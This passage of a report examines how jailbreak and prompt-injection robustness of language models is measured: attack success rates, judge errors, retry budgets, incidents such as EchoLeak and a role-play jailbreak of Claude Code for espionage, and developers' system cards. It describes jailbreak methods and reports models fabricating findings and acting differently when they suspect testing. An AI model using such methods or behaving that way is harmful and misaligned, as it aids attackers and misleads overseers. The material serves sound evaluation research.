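The extra protection varied by subject. In one comparison, Davies reports that breaking the safeguards took five hours for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers seem to have put most of their effort into the subjects that worried them most, so an average over all subjects would not accurately describe the protection in either category. Davies also found open-weight models 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

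Davies compared models' resistance to jailbreaks with their general capability and found only a weak relationship, with capability accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). He attributes the gains in safety to engineering work on safeguards. At least among the models he compared, a buyer can tell almost nothing about how well a model will resist an attacker from its score on ordinary tests.

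Seven hours is still not long for someone planning a serious crime. At $200 an hour, an expert's fee would be $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's lower limit for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Those models are newer than the ones UK AISI timed, so the two amounts do not conflict. The comparison still shows why a limit calculated for random search does not apply to a skilled person.

Once an expert has found a universal jailbreak, they can share it with others with almost no effort. A successful jailbreak is also more useful to an attacker than it used to be, because models are more capable. UK AISI reports that models now complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, compared with just over 10% in early 2024.

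### How much depends on the tester

The same system can get very different results depending on who tests it. With only random attacks, FAR.AI would have found 18 universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while one experienced person found 231 in half as many tries. UK AISI's figure of seven hours likewise reflects its own team and tools. A beginner might never succeed, while someone who had just broken a similar model might need an hour.

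Comparisons between systems are unreliable unless testers put equal effort into attacking each one. Suppose testers spend 40 hours on one model and first break it in hour 30, then spend 10 hours on a second model and find nothing. The second model looks safer, but the first would have looked just as safe after 10 hours. Even when the hours are equal, the model tested last faces better attackers, because testers learn as they go.

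Another laboratory may be unable to repeat the test. Human contestants learn from the first run, so a contest cannot be repeated with the same people under the same conditions. Hosted models can also behave differently from one run to the next. Timm and colleagues found that a provider's filter sometimes blocked a request on one run and let it through on another. They published only a redacted account of the jailbreaks that worked, and share the full version with governments, AI developers and established security researchers. This precaution is sensible, but it means most readers have to take the results on trust.

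Automated search is easier to repeat, but because it looks for the highest score from the judge, it may find answers that the judge labels harmful but that wouldn't help a criminal. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successes by hand, and they warn that judges based on language models are open to attack like any other model. If nobody checks, a longer search can raise the measured success rate without producing more harmful answers.

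The results also go out of date quickly. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 at the end of June 2026 and had to test Grok 4.5 two weeks later. The expert had found ten biological jailbreaks in Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 no longer had those, but it had at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in every other domain. By December, Gray Swan's tracker included Grok 4.7 and Claude Fable 5.2, and the July results may not apply to either.

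Developers are told about weaknesses so that they can fix them, and a fix may make a bad result out of date. A good result can also go out of date without any change to the model, because someone invents a better attack. In CAISI's exercise, the measured attack success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 11% to 81%, although the model had not changed.

Testers can make an adaptive test partly repeatable by saving the attacks they find and rerunning them on later versions of the system. The saved attacks are a fixed suite, so testers still have to search for new ones.

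## What attacks on deployed systems show

Researchers and testers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far. Criminals and spies have their own aims and budgets, so they may never use a weakness that a test reveals.

### The sceptical case

Most attack tests of image classifiers give the attacker a randomly chosen picture and allow only small changes to it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make changes too small to notice, and found no convincing example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which always works and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Someone who pirates a boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but can crop the picture heavily because viewers don't mind.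 Gilmer and colleagues accept that spammers, pirates and malware authors are real attackers, but they object to the rules of the tests.

A defence developed under the usual limit on how much an attacker may change a picture may fail when the attacker ignores that limit. "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" tested the best available defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within the limit. Altering only the background of each picture, which left the digit readable, defeated the defence every time. Drawing a line across the picture at random also worked, typically within about six tries. An attacker can even submit unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong, and a defence that lowers average accuracy makes this easier. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees with part of this argument and writes in the paper that the number of errors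 matters less for security than whether an attacker can easily find and repeat them.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database for attacks that used gradients or adversarial examples and found none. They then studied about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a security company's detector could not classify confidently. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that have been known for decades. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) later described all 9,000 pages as having evaded the detector, but the original team says that the detector's results were inconclusive and that experts had to review the pages, so the figure is not a count of successful attacks.

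A deployed model is usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam defence has several layers, and the first ones block attackers who send many queries to learn how it responds. A spammer has to get past every layer, so one model's robust accuracy does not measure the spammer's chance of success.

Research also tends to measure how demanding an attack is by the number of queries it takes, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winner submitted last. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences and found that only three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort.

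### What the sceptics have not shown

Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". An incident database contains only attacks that someone noticed, understood and reported, and many others could have gone unnoticed. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), 22 of 25 organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, and most security engineers could not detect attacks on them.

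*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the ones that work best. A gradient attack is a reasonable test even if no criminal uses one, because it quickly finds errors that a patient attacker might find by trial and error.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the sceptical argument for network intrusion detection systems, because outsiders cannot see inside them and are not meant to query them. The argument is weaker for products that anyone can buy. Researchers who reverse-engineered the antivirus program Cylance found a way to make malware look harmless to it. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) generally advise companies against paying for robust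 models, but regard robust methods as one of the only workable defences for this kind of product.

They reviewed eight supposedly real attacks, including this one. They classified six as academic experiments or weaknesses that outsiders had reported to the owner. An attack on voice verification, for instance, seemed to need a room of known size and a fixed distance from the microphone. The other two were Microsoft's alleged copying of Google's search results, which Microsoft denied, and a fraud against China's tax authorities.

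However, Raff and colleagues had first removed cases in which people attacked a system without machine learning tools, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist posts. If real attackers prefer simple methods, leaving out these cases makes real attacks look rarer than they are.

### Frauds against face recognition

The tax fraud became public in 2021. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, prosecutors in Shanghai charged two people who had operated since 2018. The group bought photographs and personal data, made videos in which the faces nodded and blinked, and fed the videos to the tax platform in place of the camera's picture. Its shell company could then issue fake tax invoices to clients.

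The 500 million yuan (US$76.2 million) is the total value of the invoices, not the amount stolen. Raff and colleagues write that the group fraudulently obtained $77 million by invoicing the government, but according to the newspaper, prosecutors described fake invoices for clients. The loss to the state would depend on how those clients used them.

This was an injection attack, so the spoofing tests described earlier would not have covered it. Tests can therefore be unrealistic because they include attacks that nobody uses or because they leave out the one that criminals choose.

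A smaller case led to a conviction in Nanjing. A man bought the personal data of 1.95 million people, used face-swapping software to get into 23 accounts on a financial platform, and stole 15,996 yuan, about 700 yuan per account. He was sentenced to four and a half years. These details come from the OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025), an incident monitor entry whose summary is marked as AI-generated, so they are less certain than a court record.

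### Flaws that researchers demonstrated

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an organisation's emails and documents. The security company Aim Security showed that one email could make Copilot find other data and send it out in a form the attacker could read, even if the recipient clicked on nothing. *EchoLeak* (2025) calls this a "real-world" exploit in its full title. Copilot was a deployed product, but the demonstration came from security researchers rather than malicious attackers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known exploitation against customers.

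Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. These ratings reflect how much damage an attack could do and how easy it would be, but they don't measure how often anyone has tried one.

Researchers found a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when it had access to a user's Gmail account. It was reported in June 2025 and fixed by early August, again with no evidence of a campaign against the public. But the stolen data would have left from the service's own computers, so the user's browser and an employer's monitoring software might not have recorded the theft. A lack of reported victims is therefore weak evidence that nobody exploited such a flaw, unless the provider has searched its own logs.

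### An espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operation had about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The stolen material included login details and data from internal databases. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

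The attackers got past Claude's safeguards through role-play, claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also divided the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Role-play is a familiar jailbreak, so in that respect the real attack resembled laboratory ones. A fixed test suite that judges each answer separately could still miss an attack split into small tasks, because many of the answers would look harmless.

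A successful jailbreak did not guarantee a successful attack. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, such as login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. A test that counts harmful-looking answers as successes would overstate how much those answers helped attackers.

The facts come from Anthropic alone. The company does not name the victims, can see only how people use its own models, and has a commercial interest in arguing that defenders need Claude too. But it was also disclosing that spies had misused its own product, which reflects badly on the company. The handful of intrusions among 30 targets shows how often the hacking succeeded. The success rate for jailbreaking can't be calculated from the report, because it does not give the number of requests that Claude refused or of other groups that tried the same thing and gave up.

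### Prompt injections on the web in 2026

The evidence from 2026 is mainly of attempted attacks. In April, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. A program looked for typical phrases, a language model classified the intent of each match, and people checked the results. Most matches were harmless text, such as articles about prompt injection. Many of the real injections were pranks or attempts to make AI assistants promote a business. A small number were written to steal data, and some were written to delete the user's files.

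Google found few signs that attackers were using the advanced methods researchers published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google does not give the number of pages. The search also left out most social media and could miss injections with unusual wording.

The security company Forcepoint did a similar search. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspects organised tools. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. Such pages prove that someone attempted an attack, but not that any agent sent a payment.

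### Why cases do not give a rate

These cases show that attackers adapt to the system they are attacking and that simple methods often suffice. They do not show how often attacks succeed, because nobody has counted the failures. The man in Nanjing got into 23 accounts, which would be a success rate of 23% if he tried 100 accounts and 0.23% if he tried 10,000. Undetected successes would also change the rate. Anthropic says the espionage campaign was eventually detected because it was sustained, so a smaller operation might have gone unnoticed.

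The share of inputs that are attacks matters as well, because it helps to decide whether a robust model is worth its lower average accuracy. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack defeats the ordinary model, that the robust model handles attacked inputs as well as any others, and that all errors cost the same. The robust model is then better if

p × A > z,

where p is the share of inputs that are attacks, A is the ordinary model's accuracy and z is the accuracy that the robust model gives up. If A is 95% and p is 1%, a company should give up at most 0.95 percentage points.

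The second assumption unduly favors robust models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model described earlier, which is 73.71% accurate under attack, would make fewer errors than the best ordinary model only if attacks made up more than about 7% of inputs. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about 0.08%. A bank might well face attacks at that rate, but a photo-sorting app probably would not.

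### Data that would connect tests with use

Companies can estimate p by checking a random sample of their system's decisions, which Raff and colleagues recommend even where nobody expects an attack. By the rule of three, if 3,000 checked decisions include no attacks, p is probably at most 0.1%. That could still mean 1,000 attacks a day in a service that makes a million daily decisions. The estimate also depends on reviewers recognising attacks, and some reviewers might have accepted the tax group's videos.

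To compare an attack test with real use, a company would need to record:

- failed attempts as well as successful ones, and which layer of the system stopped each failure
- how many times each attacker tried, so that the attempt budgets match
- the type of attack, in the same categories as the test
- the version of the model and its safeguards at the time
- what the attacker gained, and how the company found out.

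Suppose a test estimates that an attacker has a 2% chance of succeeding within ten tries, and the company logs 1,000 attackers who each made ten tries. About 20 should have succeeded. If 60 did, the attackers probably knew something the testers did not. If only five did, the attackers may have been less skilled than the testers, another layer may have stopped them, or the company may have missed some successes. Checking a random sample of the attempts the system accepted would help test the last explanation.

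Companies have little reason to publish records of attacks on their systems, since these reveal weaknesses to customers and criminals. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) used an anonymous survey to estimate how many security incidents practitioners had seen that never reached the media, though a survey can count only the attacks that respondents noticed.

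## Whether published attack results can be compared

Unlike incidents, attack tests produce rates, which people use to rank models, defences and jailbreaks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates often don't support these rankings.

They treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate, because testers try some attacks on some harmful requests but want to draw a conclusion about a much larger set. Comparing two ASRs therefore requires two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that it makes sense to compare the quantities the two rates estimate. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate measures its own quantity properly.

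A drug trial could fail the first condition. If 65% of patients on a new drug were alive after two years and 40% of patients on an old one were alive after three, the results would not show that the new drug was better, however many patients took part, because the survival rates cover different periods. Chouldechova and colleagues say that no reasonable medical study would make this mistake, but that attack studies often make similar ones.

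An attack success rate (ASR) has a clear meaning only if testers state what counts as a harmful answer, which population of requests the rate is meant to represent, and what the attacker knows and is allowed to do. Running the same test on two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a developer may have trained one of them on the test's prompts.

### One answer against 392

Their main example is a study by Huang and colleagues, who compared their jailbreak, Generation Exploitation, with an established one, GCG. On the model Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG.

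GCG searches for a string of text that makes the model comply when an attacker adds it to a harmful request. Huang and colleagues ran this search for 500 steps per request, then generated one answer with the final string. Generation Exploitation changes the settings that control how the model picks its words. For this attack, Huang and colleagues generated eight answers with each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 answers per request. A scoring program picked the answer that looked most harmful, and the judge assessed that answer.

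The 0.31 therefore estimates how often a single answer is harmful, while the 0.89 estimates, roughly, how often at least one of 392 answers is. A request that gets a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 98% chance of getting at least one in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, in which GCG also gets 392 tries, each with a different string from its search. GCG might still have a lower success rate in that comparison, but the published figures don't show whether it would.

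They also tested whether the settings themselves make a model easier to jailbreak. For each of 100 harmful requests, they generated 49 answers under each of the 49 combinations of settings. The ASR for a single answer stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, where the model's choice of words is most random. But the ASR for at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature.

Raising the temperature made many requests less likely to succeed on a single try, but it moved others from almost no chance to a small one. The average ASR for one try can then stay the same while the ASR over many tries rises, as in the earlier table of attempt budgets. A higher temperature may therefore help an attacker a lot, but only if they can keep trying.

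### Plain requests sent 50 times

The same problem can make an elaborate jailbreak look more effective than it is. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models and counted an attack as successful if any of about 50 tries worked. As a baseline, they sent each harmful request without a jailbreak, but only once. For Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in their study, the baseline attack success rate (ASR) was 0.31.

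Chouldechova and colleagues sent this model the same 160 plain requests 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers succeeded. The best jailbreak in the original study had an attack success rate of 88%, with a margin of 4 percentage points, and most of the others were below 60%. Repeating plain requests did about as well as the best jailbreak and better than most.

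This result comes from one old model at an unusually high temperature, since Huang and colleagues had not gone above 1.0. The judge also differed from the one Chu and colleagues used, so we can't tell from scores of 0.83 and 0.88 which method is stronger. But anyone claiming that a new jailbreak works should compare it with plain requests sent equally often, because an attacker needs no skill to repeat a plain request.

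Two papers can use the same name for different measures. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one attack works. Yu and colleagues, in their study of the jailbreak generator GPTFuzzer, use it for the success rate of the single best attack. If three attacks each work on a different third of the requests, the first measure gives 100% and the second gives 33%.

### Test requests that are not harmful

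A high attack success rate may also come from requests that a model has no reason to refuse. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Sent without any attack, these requests succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model, and 80% to 94% of the time in some categories, including adult content. One request in that category asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which the policies don't forbid under any reasonable reading.

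Chu and colleagues also reported that political activities had the highest ASR of any category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 0.80, even though OpenAI explicitly prohibits them. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in this category and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven, and be allowed in two. A model that refused only the clear violation would have an ASR of 0.90 in this category.

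Comparisons between categories are unreliable even when every request is harmful, because nobody has matched the requests for difficulty. A model may seem weaker on adult content than on hate speech because the suite's developers wrote adult-content requests that are harder to refuse. Differences between hazards in AILuminate have the same problem. If the requests were a random sample of real use, the comparison would at least show which category of harmful request the model answers more often in practice.

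### How judge errors change the rate

Let *a* be the true success rate, which is the share of answers that really are harmful. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. For tests with one answer per request,

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

The first term counts the harmful answers the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable systems, each with a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge's error rates in the table follow from the accuracy and ASRs they give.

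| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's true positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's false positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

System B looks considerably worse, although the only difference is how the judge scores its answers. The judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this, because it is 80% for both systems.

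If testers know both error rates for a system, they can reverse the formula:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This calculation produced the earlier estimate of 19% from AILuminate's measured rate of 40%. It works only with error rates measured on the same system under the same kind of attack, and few studies publish those.

When the judge's error rates are the same for two systems, the systems stay in the right order on average, but the gap between them is multiplied by TPR − FPR. With system B's judge, a true difference of 20 points would be measured as 12.

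False alarms matter most for well-defended systems. With a good judge that has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, two systems with true attack success rates of 0.1% and 1% have expected ASRs of 2.1% and 2.9%. One system is ten times as vulnerable as the other, but their scores differ by less than a percentage point, and false alarms make up most of each score.

Retries make a false alarm more likely. If every answer is harmless and the judge wrongly flags 1% of them at random, the chance of at least one false alarm is 39% in 50 answers and 98% in 392. False alarms could also have affected the experiment with plain requests, since a judge that wrongly flagged 3.5% of answers at random would have produced an ASR of 0.83 with no harmful answers. The jailbreaks in that comparison also had about 50 tries, so they would have had the same advantage, but a temperature of 2.0 may produce more garbled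 text that a judge would wrongly flag. Huang and colleagues had to filter out some answers because their judge had flagged text that contained only control symbols.

Evidence suggests that judges treat systems differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues scored one jailbreak with two judges, and the choice of judge changed which model looked safer. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

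*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) compared two widely used judges on more than five million answers. The gap between the judges' verdicts varied by as much as 25% between attacks and 24% between models. The paper recommends that anyone who proposes a new attack or defence check about 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand. A sample of that size is enough to catch a judge that fails badly, but too small to correct a low attack success rate. If the judge wrongly flags five of 100 harmless answers, its actual false positive rate could be from about 2% to 11%.

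### Small samples and unstated settings

Beyer and colleagues also examine the stages before judging. Most sets of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 requests, and researchers often use just part of a set, sometimes as few as 40 requests, without explaining how they chose them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. If two attacks were tested on separate samples of this size, their success rates would need to differ by about 11 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Testing both on the same requests usually gives a more precise comparison, provided the researchers publish the result for each request.

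Unstated settings can cause differences of a similar size. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct several times, with small changes that a careful researcher might consider unimportant. The chat template in the table is the fixed text that shows the model where each speaker's turn begins. Unless the table lists a different setting, the runs used Meta's template, a strict filter on the characters an attack may contain, and the model's usual numerical precision.

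| Change to the setup | ASR |
|---|---|
| Template from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Filter from a common GCG program | 78% |
| None | 77% |
| Filter that also allows unusual characters | 73% |
| Model compressed to 8-bit numbers | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

A research team that tested a model with one template and its new defence with another could report an eight-point improvement that the defence did not cause. Attacks also need a strict filter, because they may otherwise include control symbols that an ordinary user cannot enter. Beyer and colleagues found that even widely used programs often fail to exclude such attacks.

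Attacks also differ in how much computing they use. With its default settings, GCG needs about 256,000 passes through the model for each request, while PAIR, which has a language model rewrite the prompt, needs at most about 60,000. Researchers usually run GCG with those defaults, which makes it look inefficient, although it can reach a substantial ASR in far fewer steps. Beyer and colleagues suggest comparing the attacks' ASRs when both use the same amount of computing, or comparing how much computing each needs to reach a target ASR.

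Some tests favour particular models by accident. Many automated attacks search for a prompt that makes the model begin its answer with a set phrase, usually "Sure, here" followed by a restatement of the request. A model that tends to agree using different wording is harder to make start this way, so it looks more robust than it is. The same problem can make a defence look stronger than it is. R2D2, a model trained to resist the GCG attack, also did fairly well against other attacks that aim for the set phrase, but it remained vulnerable to PAIR, which relies much less on the phrase.

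Other tests make every model look safer by having it always choose the most likely next word. The model then gives the same answer each time, which makes the test easy to repeat. But chatbots normally choose words with some randomness, so a model that passes may still give harmful answers to some users.

Beyer and colleagues acknowledge arguments against stricter standards. Large tests are expensive, especially for universities, and 50 requests can be enough when an attack has a large effect. Judges will always make mistakes because language is ambiguous, but no other method works at this scale. Flawed measures also need not stop progress, since research on image generation advanced quickly despite criticism of its measures.

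These problems matter less when the claimed difference is large. Nasr and colleagues raised attack success rates against published defences from near zero to above 90%, and a different template or a sample of 100 requests could not have accounted for that change. But if a paper claims that a new defence lowers the attack success rate from 30% to 24%, any of the problems above could easily account for the difference.

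### Why classifiers are easier to compare

Researchers who test image classifiers have had similar trouble, as the many broken defences show, but their problem is more clearly defined. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the move to language models has made progress harder to measure. Their co-authors Carlini and Tramèr had earlier helped break many of the classifier defences.

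Tests of language models lack the labels and the limits on pixel changes that classifier tests use. People disagree about what is harmful, and a non-expert human judge may be unable to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Without a limit on what the attacker may write, testers also have to decide which successes count. For example, a model that repeats harmful text from the prompt when asked has given the attacker no new information.

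Strong attacks are also harder to find for text than for images. Automated search is reliably better than people at finding errors in image classifiers, because it can follow the gradient. A program can't adjust words by tiny amounts, and in early 2025 Rando and colleagues wrote that people still found worse failures than programs did. A robust accuracy from a standard program such as AutoAttack is therefore more repeatable than an attack success rate (ASR) that depends on who attacked.

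A language model used as a judge can itself be attacked, as Nasr and colleagues warned, and it may also resemble the defence under test. In the extreme case, a developer could build the same judge into the product and block every answer it flags. The attack success rate (ASR) would then be zero, even if the judge had missed harmful answers.

Companies sometimes update closed models without announcing it. If two teams test a model with the same name a month apart and get different attack success rates, they may not be able to tell whether the difference comes from the model, the attack or the judge.

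Rando and colleagues mention the counterargument that jailbreaks may be a simpler problem than attacks on classifiers, because a classifier has to label every picture correctly, whereas a safeguard only has to prevent certain outputs. This may make a defence easier to build, but it doesn't help testers agree on what those outputs are. Rando and colleagues propose that researchers state whether a study is meant to expose a real security weakness or to advance scientific understanding. One clear example of serious harm can be enough to expose a weakness, but scientific comparisons need narrower problems with precise rules, such as the pixel limits used for image classifiers.

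### Counting successful attacks

Some companies report how many successful attacks they have found, which is even less informative than a rate. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated prompt injection tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither copy had seen.

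| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks the tool hijacked | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks it found | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Tasks later hijacked in the trained copy, at worst | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

PISmith was the stronger attacker by both counts, but the model trained on its attacks was easier to hijack. The researchers think this happened partly because both tools kept rewording the same few tricks. One tool met its variety requirement by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. Thousands of successful attacks may therefore exploit only a few weaknesses.

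The evidence is only suggestive. A difference of 19 against 11 in 40 tasks could be due to chance. The result was the same in three of the four setups the researchers tried, but four coin tosses give at least three heads 5 times in 16.

The same researchers built a training system called PIPETTE, for which a vendor could accurately quote two very different figures. Standard injection attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average against models trained with PIPETTE, but attackers who kept rewriting their prompts for about 250 tries hijacked up to 10% of tasks. The second test allowed many more tries and used only 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen because simple attacks already worked on them.

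PromptGuard, a detector that throws out suspicious documents, had the same weakness as the imaginary agent that stopped work at every suspicious sentence. In one test it blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE, but the agent it protected finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks because PromptGuard also threw out information the agent needed.

### What developers publish about new models

When AI companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, risks and test results. The table below compares Anthropic's statements about three releases in autumn 2026. It draws on Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026), its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) and its announcement *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). For the November release, it uses Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude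 Mythos 5.2* (2026) and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

| | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary capability | Mythos 5.1 substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all cyber tests | At least equal to Mythos 5.1 on all reported cyber tests | Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws |
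| Resistance to attack | No critical-severity jailbreak found for Fable 5.1 | No critical-severity jailbreak found; similar to or better than Opus 5 on prompt injection | Fable's safeguards as robust as in 5.1 |
| Harmless requests | Fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch | Rarely refused | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, harmful and harmless requests together |
| Safeguards | One model with two levels of safeguards | Agent tests run without the extra safeguards of the finished product | One model with two levels of safeguards |
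| Outside testers | METR | Frontier Design and METR | UK AISI, Frontier Design and METR |

The statements about attacks compare each model with an earlier one, which helps a customer who already uses Opus 5 but not one choosing between companies. Calling a model "as robust as" the previous version can also hide a gradual decline. If each of five releases were two points easier to attack than the last, and the developer called each difference comparable, the fifth would be ten points worse than the model before the first. Publishing success rates with the number of attempts allowed would reveal this decline. The earlier figures for prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5, at one, ten and 100 attempts, can serve as a baseline for later models if testers keep the attacks and the judge the same.

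The result "No critical-severity jailbreak found" means little without the number of attempts. It also omits how many less severe jailbreaks the testers found.

Short summaries tend to omit qualifications. In its announcement, Anthropic calls Opus 5.5 "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". In the card, Anthropic says that the model performed similarly to Opus 5 or better, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

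Anthropic recorded 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 in early testing, and Help Net Security reports reductions of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. This is probably an improvement for users with legitimate work, but a count of blocks doesn't separate harmless requests from attacks. Suppose the old safeguards blocked 1,000 requests, of which 50 were attacks, and the new ones block 450. The new ones may still stop all 50 attacks, or only 20, and the reduction is 55% either way. Supporting the claim of equal robustness requires reporting the share of attacks stopped alongside the number of blocks.

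The table's row on safeguards affects how the other rows can be compared. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards, so a test of Mythos provides little evidence of how well those safeguards resist attack. In agent tests without the extra production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. This result reflects the behavior of the model itself, and a finished product might block some of those requests.

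Attack results also depend on how a customer reaches the model. Anthropic reports that safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat service, improved how the earlier Opus 5 handled harmful requests, and that the model did less well through the API without a system prompt. With Llama 3.1, however, leaving out the system message made the attack less successful, so testers can't assume which way such a change will move the result.

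Outside testing is valuable, but a list of testers doesn't show what they tested. For the 5.1 models, METR examined the ability to do AI research, which has nothing to do with jailbreaks. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the November card, the card places UK AISI's tests under alignment and METR's report under dangerous capabilities, with a separate section for prompt injection in agents. The names of three respected testers therefore don't establish that any of them tried to break Fable's safeguards.

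The list of sections also shows that a card can cover a subject that news about the release leaves out. If even the card omits an attack rate or an attempt budget, readers can conclude only that the developer didn't publish the figure, because it may still have run the test.

According to Help Net Security, the newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it detects a test, its measured attack success rate may be too low, and the comparison would be unfair to a less suspicious model.

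OpenAI's figures are more exact but hard to interpret. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), a press account of OpenAI's own results, reports that OpenAI scored the model's robustness at 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. The corresponding failure rates are 0.01% and 2.87%, so indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often as direct ones, even though the two scores look close.

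OpenAI's 2.87% failure rate for GPT-6 Sol also looks close to the 2.3% that Gray Swan's tracker gives for Gemini 4 Argon within 15 prompt injections. If OpenAI's figure is for a single attempt, and every case is equally difficult, at least one of 15 independent attempts on GPT-6 Sol would succeed 35% of the time. If it covers many attempts, the two models may be about equally robust, or GPT-6 Sol may be more robust if its attackers were more skilled.

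## How an evaluation report can present both results

Rules on AI evaluation may require a developer to test a system, document the results or publish them. A developer can meet the first two requirements without publishing any figures.

### What the law and official guidance ask for

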